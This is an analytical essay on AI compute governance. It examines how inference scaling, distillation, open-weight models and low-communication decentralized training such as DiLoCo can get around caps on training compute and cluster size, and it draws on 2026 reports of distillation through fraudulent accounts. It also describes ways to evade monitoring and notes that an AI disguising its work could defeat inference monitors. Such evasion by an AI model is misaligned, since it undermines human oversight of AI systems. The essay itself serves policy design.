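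Checking a formal proof takes little computation, but writing one may take much more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI-generated solution whose ordinary proof filled 18 pages. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain. Outside mathematics and software, many useful answers cannot be written in a form that a program can check.

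### Why a cap on training does not count this

A single task takes far fewer operations than training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations (FLOP) per token, so a cyber task with 50 million tokens takes at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 training cap. The true number is lower because many of the tokens are text that the agent rereads, and chips can reuse part of the earlier computation. A billion tokens would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

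Counting run-time compute toward the cap would therefore change little. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre applies his limit of 10^27 FLOP to all the compute that goes into a model's output, not just to training. A model trained with half that amount could still work on more than a million tasks, using a billion tokens on each, before reaching the limit.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference compute. Ansari suggests that repeated sampling or longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise require training with 10^26. He gives no measurement for this example, but it matches the middle row of the table based on Villalobos and Atkinson.

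The drafters of a cap could respond by lowering it. If they expect that running a model for longer will help users as much as 10 times more training compute, they can set the cap at a tenth of what it would otherwise be. But Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that this gain is 100 to 1,000 times larger for tasks whose answers are easy to check than for most language tasks. A cap low enough to account for hacking or mathematics would be far stricter than most other uses require.

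Falling prices let more people afford large amounts of computation. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average that leaves out one extreme case gives a factor of 27. If the cost of solving hard mathematics problems fell at the lower rate, the $220,000 search would cost about $8,000 a year later. But the estimates vary enormously, and part of the decline comes from newly trained models, which a strict cap might delay.

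### Why running is harder to limit than training

A training run needs many chips at once because it has to perform its operations within weeks or months. Running the finished model takes only a few, because it mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model, which is fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

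Limiting inference also requires watching more places than limiting training. A developer trains a model once, usually at a site inspectors can find, but anyone who obtains the weights can run it wherever they have suitable chips. Banning inference on a cluster would also end all its ordinary uses, whereas banning a training run leaves existing services untouched. Under the regime Barnett describes, people could keep using existing models, which makes the restrictions easier to accept.

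If somebody did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to ensure that nobody ran it. Barnett considers looking for prohibited work or letting chips run only approved models, which resemble Scher's methods for automated research. Either method would have to cover every cluster large enough to run that model.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because other countries could not verify that every copy was gone. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions. Someone might also have extracted the weights before inspectors arrived, and the developer would be best placed to do so.

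Monitoring how people use models raises difficulties that counting training operations does not. Ansari notes that inspecting individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than inspecting a training run. He assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Many of the methods also depend on recognizing what a system is doing, so a system that disguised its work could defeat them.

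The advantage may return if dangerous performance takes a lot of inference, because, as Barnett points out, only large clusters might then be able to supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. The 2026 results support this only in part. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, the $220,000 spent on Erdős problems would pay for about as much chip time as 16 H100s provide in seven or eight months, so a hidden cluster of that size could do the work, but slowly. The cyber tasks, at around $10 per attempt, would take little of its time.

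### What a speed cap bounds

Aguirre would limit the rate at which an AI system computes as well as the total. One way to enforce such a limit would be to restrict which chips can connect to each other, and so how large a group can work together. The maximum output under a speed cap is

tokens per second = operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. In many large models, these are only a small fraction of the total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active.

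Dividing the output by 10 tokens per second, roughly three times the speed of ordinary speech, gives the number of copies that could run in parallel at that pace. The table applies this calculation to several limits from treaty drafts and proposals.

| Limit on speed | Tokens per second, 100 billion active parameters | Parallel copies, 100 billion active parameters | Parallel copies, 5.1 billion active parameters |
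|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre's cap) | 5 × 10^8 | 50 million | 980 million |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (*A Narrow Path*) | 5 × 10^7 | 5 million | 98 million |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre's reporting threshold) | 5 × 10^6 | 500,000 | 9.8 million |
| 16 H100s (unmonitored under Scher and colleagues) | 8 × 10^4 | 8,000 | 155,000 |

Real systems produce fewer tokens than this because chips have to fetch the weights from memory for each new token and often wait for the data. Running many copies together helps because they can share each fetch, but each copy also needs memory for its own text. The figures are therefore upper limits for models of those two sizes, and a smaller model could run in greater numbers.

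A copy also does less work than a person. At 10 tokens per second, it produces 36,000 tokens an hour, but AISI found that agents need millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour. If they need 5 million, Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about as much work as 360,000 people do, and the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do about as much as a small company of 57. This conversion is crude, since AISI studied only cyber and software tasks and counted reread text in full, but the cap would still permit a very large workforce.

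A fixed cap on operations per second also becomes less restrictive as models become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, the same hardware could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, even under a fixed speed cap.

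A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s also does little to slow an individual copy. One copy running at 1,000 tokens per second, a hundred times the pace assumed in the table, needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of the rated speed of one H100. In practice, memory and the connections between chips limit a copy's speed long before the cap does. Holding every copy to 10 tokens per second would require a separate limit of 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on each one, far below the speed of a home graphics card.

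Total computation is speed multiplied by time, so a slow system can eventually spend as many tokens on a problem as a fast one. At its rated speed, the cluster of 16 H100s could process 50 million tokens in about 10 minutes and a billion in three and a half hours, provided many copies could share the work. At a tenth of that speed, the same jobs would take less than two hours and about a day and a half. A speed cap therefore limits how much work a system can finish by a given date, but someone who can wait can still get a single answer of the same quality.

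Counting operations is not enough to enforce a limit on the tokens spent on each task, because the count does not show where one task ends and the next begins. AISI's best models managed only 2-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but a user could get around a limit of that size by saving the model's summary and continuing in a new session, which is essentially what agents already do when they run out of context. To prevent this, a monitor would have to understand what the system was working on, and the limit would no longer be independent of the system's behavior.

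### Which dangers depend on quantity

A speed cap is most useful against dangers that require a lot of work at once. An AI needs many more tokens to attack thousands of organizations in the same week than to attack one, and it would also need many to hold personal conversations with millions of voters. Human oversight also depends on how much text the AI produces. Even 8,000 copies running at 10 tokens per second each would write the equivalent of a long novel every two seconds, which no team of people could read.

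Aguirre's main concern is a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors. If that process needs millions of copies or many experiments, limiting the speed of computation would slow it. However, he accepts in Keep the Future Human that his caps might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He also expects a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AI capable of seriously disrupting society.

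Other dangers come from a single result. Workable instructions for making a pathogen may fit on a few pages, and an attacker needs them only once. Code that exploits a newly discovered flaw in widely used software also has to be produced only once, because anyone can copy it. If a model can produce such a result, restricting it to one copy instead of a million may only delay the harm.

Hacking attempts are easier to check than pathogen designs. A program that exploits a software flaw either works or fails, so a hacker can run many attempts and let the computer pick out the successes. A proposed change to a virus usually needs laboratory testing, which is slow and expensive and may expose the people doing it. AISI expects weaker gains from extra compute where feedback is delayed or noisy, so more tokens would probably help less with designing a pathogen than with hacking. The difficulty of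 testing would not protect against a model that already knew enough to give good instructions on its first attempt.

AI research involves both kinds of danger. Finding a much more efficient training method may take many copies and many experiments, so a speed cap would slow the search. Once found, though, the method could spread as a few pages of text.

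## How distillation and reuse pass capability to cheaply trained models

Developers can also make a capable model with little new computation by training it on a stronger model's answers, or by downloading an existing model and improving it. If a cap counts only the newest training run, it leaves out the computation that produced the earlier model, which is most of the total. How much this weakens the cap depends on whether stronger models already exist when it takes effect, and on whether anyone is still allowed to build them.

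### What a count of the final run leaves out

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the one token that came next in the text. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all possible next tokens. After "she poured the", a teacher might give "tea" 50 percent, "coffee" 30 percent and "gravel" almost nothing, so the student learns more from each position than it would from the single word in the text. People who can only read a teacher's written answers, such as paying customers, can use those answers as training text instead.

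Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the cost, which simplifies to

total ≈ 6nd + 2Nd + 6ND

The student has n parameters and trains on d tokens, while the teacher has N parameters and trained on D tokens. Training the student takes 6nd operations, running the teacher over the student's text takes 2Nd, and training the teacher took 6ND. A compute count that covers only the student's training run includes just the 6nd.

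Suppose a 10-billion-parameter student trains on 2 trillion tokens, and its 100-billion-parameter teacher trained on 20 trillion. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the teacher takes 4 × 10^23, and training it took 1.2 × 10^25, so the student's training run is about 1 percent of the total.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated, such as practice problems with worked solutions. Developers often generate far more than they need and use other models to filter the results. Counting only the compute used in the final training run leaves out the compute used to generate and filter this data, including the data that was discarded, and to train the models that did so. Epoch AI points out that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rubrics. Reward models, which score a model's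 answers during reinforcement learning, also take compute to train and run.

A developer can also continue training an existing model, which already has most of its abilities. The compute count for the new run then leaves out the original pre-training, which usually uses by far the most compute.

### How much developers save

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes BERT's own training, so the two models together took more compute than BERT alone.

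According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute budget, a relatively extreme case because phi-4 used so much synthetic text. That figure includes generating the text but not training GPT-4o, the stronger model that helped write it.

Busbridge and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments, with students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training with the same student compute, as long as that compute stayed below a threshold that rose with the student's size. Above the threshold, ordinary training did at least as well. When a teacher had to be trained for just one student, ordinary training always gave a better student for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues think this is to be expected,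 since otherwise a developer could get a better model by splitting the same compute between a teacher and a student than by training one model directly on the data.

Distillation is therefore most useful to a developer who does not have to pay to train the teacher. A company that does train one can spread the cost by distilling it into a family of models, as Meta did with the smaller Llama 4 models. A developer who uses another company's model as the teacher pays nothing for its training beyond the price of access.

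### Whether stronger teachers exist

Under a cap that binds everyone from the start, no teacher model is trained with more compute than the cap allows. Developers could still distill their best models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but they would have no stronger model to copy.

Developers could still make some gains under a cap on single training runs. A developer could train a teacher model up to the limit, then train a student up to the same limit, using more than twice the permitted compute in total. It could also run a model on problems with checkable answers and train on the rare successes, which turns run-time computation into a lasting improvement in the model. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 99 percent of that computation produces discarded answers, and a count of the final training run includes none of the computation spent on the attempts. How much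 developers could gain this way depends largely on how many useful problems have reliable checkers.

If stronger models already exist when the cap takes effect, developers can distill part of their capability into models trained within the limit. Like other catch-up progress, these gains eventually run out if the cap stops all further large training runs. If the cap binds only some developers, the others keep training stronger models, and the capability that capped developers can copy keeps rising.

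Busbridge and colleagues found that making the teacher stronger eventually makes a given student worse, because the student has more and more trouble imitating the teacher. This effect, called the capacity gap, means that a small student cannot simply absorb everything a giant model can do. But a developer can choose a weaker teacher or train a larger student. The researchers also measured only how well models predicted English web text, and did not test whether reasoning or skill with tools passes from teacher to student in the same way.

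### Whether students can overtake their teachers

In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student had a lower loss than its teacher. But they allowed teachers to be smaller than their students, so this does not show that a small student can generally beat a large teacher.

Further reinforcement learning is a more promising way for a student to overtake its teacher. Imitation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, whereas a student rewarded for passing a software test can find solutions that its teacher never found. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly through reinforcement learning, but that experiment did not compare a distilled student with its teacher, so it is only indirect evidence that a student could overtake its teacher.

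The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so the student could become more capable than the teacher, although it may also learn to exploit the teacher's grading mistakes.

It therefore seems likely that some students could surpass their teachers on tasks where results can be checked reliably. The extra training would use the student's own compute allowance, so a cap that counts post-training would still limit it. But distillation would let the student start from a much higher level than its own pre-training could have reached.

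### What developers disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The requests focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during one developer's campaign, that developer redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

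OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to Congress that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI accused Moonshot, one of the developers Anthropic had named. The strongest claim came the same month from US security agencies, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which accused six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy for developing AI.

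China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accusers also have an interest in the matter: Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these developers, and Anthropic campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic can examine its own traffic, so it has good evidence that the exchanges took place, but its evidence about their effect is much weaker. It maintains that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Its head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News's *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. Measuring them properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

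The copied text was small compared with a pre-training dataset. NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, 16 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more heavily. If copying on this scale had a large effect, each copied token must have improved the model far more than an ordinary training token does. This is possible because the copied material was suited to post-training, where small amounts of compute have brought large gains.

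The small volume of data is a problem for a compute cap because training on it takes little compute. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train once on 16 billion tokens, half the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor training. If the exchanges were ten times as long, training would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still half their limit on post-training.

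Developers can make copying harder but probably can't stop it. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Tom's Hardware also reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, and blocking an account doesn't prevent the use of text already saved from it.

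A student model gains the same capability whether or not its developer had permission to use the teacher's outputs, so the dispute over who copied whom matters little to the technical problem. Critics accuse American developers of training on other people's work without permission, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used outputs from a Moonshot model as early training data.

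### Three ways to count the same model

Drafters and regulators have proposed different rules for deciding how much earlier computation belongs to a new model. An invented example makes the differences clear:

- A company downloads an open-weight model whose training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- It pays for access to a stronger model, whose training took 10^26 FLOP, and has it write 100 billion tokens of private training text. This teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token, so writing the text takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP.
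- The company then trains the downloaded model on this text. That model uses 50 billion parameters per token, so the training takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Rule | What it counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The new training | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Below the post-training limit of 10^23, but needs inspectors' approval |
| European Commission | The new training, the private synthetic text and the downloaded model's training | 3.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 |
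| Aguirre | All of the above and the teacher's training | 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP | Below his cap of 10^27 |

The largest total is more than 3,000 times the smallest. If the company had used ten times as much text, the new training would have taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues' rule would have prohibited it. The total under Aguirre's rule would have risen by less than 1 percent.

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the finished model, going back through any AI system that supplied data. The count stops only where a person significantly changed the material. Each student model's total includes all of its teacher's training compute, even if a hundred students share that teacher. This makes sense for a cap because every student can benefit from all of the teacher's training.

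Aguirre's rule closes the gap that distillation opens in principle, but it is harder to apply in practice. Web text now contains a great deal of AI writing, so under a strict reading, almost any new model's total could include the compute used to train the largest models whose output ended up in its data. Many developers could count this compute and still stay under Aguirre's own cap of 10^27 FLOP, but combining his rule with a cap of 10^24 might prohibit nearly all training on recent web text.

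The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, asks developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute used to train any existing weights that it builds into the model. But it may leave out the compute used to train a teacher or reward model, or to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

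The EU has a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, the company could use up to 10^24 FLOP without reaching that threshold, ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow. A generous limit is reasonable for deciding who has to document a model, since the Commission wants to spare small developers, but it would be very loose as a limit on capability. The guidelines are also not legally binding.

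The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts only the operations that adjust a model's weights, and it sets a lower limit for models that already exist. It treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP, so nobody could resume an old model's pre-training and claim the full allowance of 10^24 FLOP. Post-training also includes the later training stages of new models, although the commentary explains the lower limit only in terms of older ones. Because the limit applies to each run, inspectors would have to treat a series of runs on the same model as one.

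The rule does not count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student's total. A developer could therefore use 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on text from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, and stay below the general cap. Scher and colleagues have another way to stop this. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors all of their training data and use only approved methods, and the draft includes ways of generating data among the methods that need approval. Inspectors could therefore refuse to approve distillation from models above the cap. They would still have to recognize it, and they could not tell who or what wrote a set of good answers from the answers alone.

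Under all three rules, the count does not depend on the AI's goals, but the two broader rules require records of where the data and weights came from, which a meter on the chips at the training site cannot supply. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

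### Why open-weight models set a floor

A provider can close accounts or withdraw a model from sale, but nobody can take back all the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If governments later lowered the training cap to 10^21 FLOP, or to zero, those copies would still work. The best open-weight model released before the cap therefore sets a minimum level of capability, available to anyone with enough hardware to run it. Longer reasoning and better tools can raise performance above that level without further training.

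Scher and colleagues' post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to keep people from raising this floor very far. For a model originally trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it allows about 3 percent more compute. But post-training methods continue to improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP today.

Smaller improvements would escape monitoring altogether. Someone could train the downloaded model in the example on about 33 billion tokens with the 10^22 FLOP that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored. That is roughly twice the text in all the exchanges Anthropic reported, if those exchanges averaged a thousand tokens each.

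Open-weight models also remain available as teachers. Their users can read the full probabilities for every token, which companies that sell access to a model can withhold, and nobody can cut them off by closing an account. Users can also distill a large model into a smaller one that needs less equipment. If a model needs 13 H100s just to hold its weights, a student a tenth of that size would fit on two. The student would probably be weaker, but it would be much harder to track everyone who could run it.

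Until a cap takes effect, each stronger open release raises the minimum capability that will remain available under it. Governments that expect to need a cap could slow this by restricting the release of the most capable weights beforehand. Much of the harm from those restrictions would fall on researchers and small companies that depend on open models, possibly years before any cap existed.

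## How training spread over many sites affects limits on cluster size

Barnett gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to work. Training a dangerous model must require a large, monitored cluster, and models trained below the limit must not be dangerous. Better algorithms, longer reasoning and distillation mainly threaten the second condition. Training one model across many small sites threatens the first, because a developer could exceed the cap without owning any cluster large enough to be monitored.

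### Why inspectors look for large clusters

Inspectors can see a data center's buildings and power lines from outside, but not the operations inside. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Sites of that size need permits and grid connections, which leave records. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

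Training also needs fast links between chips. In data parallelism, the usual method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train on different text. After every step they pool their adjustments to the weights, so the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a training run update each other several times a second.

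Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training in which sites exchange updates hundreds of thousands of times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about 8 days, and the run would need about 235,000 of them, so it would take about 5,000 years.

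Treaty drafts set a registration size, above which owners must declare a cluster and open it to monitoring. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100 GPUs. The drafts rely on the assumption that smaller clusters can be left alone as long as nobody can combine many of them into one large training run.

### Training with rare exchanges

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved and average the changes:

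Δ = (1/M) × sum over all copies of (θ_old − θ_m)

M is the number of copies, θ_old is the weights they all started from, and θ_m is copy m's weights at the end of the round. Subtracting Δ from θ_old would give the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo also carries over some of the weight changes from earlier rounds, which produces better models than plain averaging. All sites then start the next round from the same new weights.

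Exchanging weights every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic between sites a hundredfold. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with chips computing half the time. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps needed 4.3. Later versions of DiLoCo avoid bursts of traffic by sending the weights in pieces while training continues, and some also compress what they send.

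### What it costs to split a run

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them gives a slightly different model than ordinary training would. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of several sizes on the same amount of text, changing only the number of copies. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary training.

| Copies | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
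|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | not tested |

DiLoCo with two copies of the model did slightly better than ordinary training at the larger model sizes. Even with a single copy, DiLoCo's extra averaging step helped, a benefit unrelated to saving traffic. Loss rose with more copies, but less so in larger models.

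These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with compute that they correspond to a noticeable amount of it. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results is

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the compute needed to keep the loss constant grows as M^0.24, where M is the number of copies. Eight copies then need about 1.6 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 copies need about 9 times as much. Using the same experiments, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 times for 8 copies and 6 times for 10,000.

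The figures for 10,000 copies are guesses, since the experiments stopped at eight. The penalty could be smaller for large models, as the table suggests. But Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of copies. These curves predicted that training with four copies would catch up with ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, yet at 10 billion it was still 0.3 percent behind.

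### The published record

Google has ordinary commercial reasons to work on these methods. In a run on hundreds of thousands of chips, some chip is nearly always broken, and in ordinary training one failure can stall all the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) changed the method so that no copy of the model has to wait for another. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and leaves out any copy that has failed or fallen behind. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training with eight copies kept 88 percent of the computing time useful, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop failed chips. With models of up to 9 billion parameters, training with eight copies scored about as well as ordinary training on standard tests.

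Most of these experiments simulated the failures, but Google also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, according to an accompanying post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026). The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run, in which volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join, and participants were paid through a blockchain. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. After every 20 minutes of training, they needed about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the chips were computing for about 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model one-seventh the size, the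 figure was about 82 percent.

The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the two models were trained on different data. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, so three years of improvements in data and methods may hide some of the performance lost by training over the internet.

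The compute figures in the next table come from the formula C ≈ 6ND.

| Run | Published | Who supplied the chips | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Largest model of Charles and colleagues | March 2025 | Google | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience | 2025 | Approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
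| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, failure tests | April 2026 | Google | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold at the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but it does not expect this within the decade because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips.

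For a cap, a training run's distance from the limit is often more relevant than its distance from the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the strictest drafts allow, and nearly 50 times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would require inspectors' approval. At Epoch AI's growth rate, a volunteer run would have passed 10^24 FLOP about three months later. That may not have happened. In late July 2026, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a Fair Observer opinion piece by a supporter of decentralized training, still listed the 72-billion-parameter run as the record for model size.

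Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how much computing volunteers could supply for training. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on donated computers, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data center that could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The first figure is 20 times the strictest cap, and the second is three times the loosest. But both networks grew while taking part was legal, and a ban would presumably drive away many volunteers and the companies that pay them.

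Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites than pre-training, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a site can do for a while with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2, the largest run of this kind that Epoch AI found, used more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, for reasons that remain unclear. If the method improves, a separate cap on post-training, such as the limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for older models, will be harder to enforce than a cap on pre-training.

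### One owner or many volunteers

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish between "distributed" and "decentralized" training. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many people contribute their own hardware and no central body is in charge. Both use the same techniques but create different problems for regulators.

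A large company that spreads a training run over many sites usually does so because it can't get enough power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would still need most of a gigawatt, so inspectors could find it easily. They could also stop the run with an order to one company.

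Detection becomes difficult when an owner chooses small sites to avoid it. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into pieces that each fall below a legal threshold, for example by renting from several cloud companies. No single company would see the whole run, so the companies would have to share customer information. Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is advancing too slowly to deal with this.

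Volunteer training runs are easy to notice, at least today. They advertise for participants, an inspector could join one, and Lidin and colleagues counted participants from public blockchain records. Stopping one could be much harder. In the fully decentralized design that Kryś and colleagues describe, machines coordinate directly with each other, new ones replace those that leave, and nobody has the authority to switch off the network.

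No training network had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B does not seem to have reached it either. A validator chose which participants' updates to include in each round, and participants exchanged the updates through one company's storage service. A government that could compel either the validator or the storage company could probably have interrupted the run. Volunteers are also less dependable than a company's own data centers. Fewer took part than the organizers had planned, so the organizers had to extend the training schedule.

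The features that protect a run from broken chips also protect it from a raid. If a government closes one of eight sites, the other seven can keep training. This matters little for a run with one owner once investigators identify the owner, but a volunteer network might keep training at sites the police haven't found.

### Finding runs on small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, evaluates how feasible it is to evade limits on cluster size by spreading training over many sites, and warns that developers who want to avoid regulation may arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Rahman recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and limits on memory as well as speed.

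A registration size given in H100-equivalents measures only how fast a cluster computes. But in DiLoCo, every site has to hold a full copy of the model and the other numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. A limit on the memory of unregistered clusters would therefore restrict how large a model each site could help train, however fast its chips were. It would also restrict which finished models people could run without registering, so it would affect a larger number of ordinary users than a speed limit alone.

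Barnett thinks a memory limit might be sufficient. It would be weaker against methods that divide one model among several sites, so that no site holds the whole model. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis, a company that develops such methods, has used them for models of about 8 billion parameters, much smaller than Covenant-72B. If a memory limit failed, Barnett's next step would be to lower the registration size itself, which would subject many more owners to inspection.

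Chip tracking starts with the hardware supply instead of the site. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could record where each new chip goes and ask owners to account for it later. A developer who needs thousands of chips would have to explain where they went, even if no single building looked suspicious. Chips bought before tracking began are harder to trace, and smuggled ones may have no records. Forensic accounting could fill some of the gaps, because the developer of a hidden run still has to pay for hardware and electricity.

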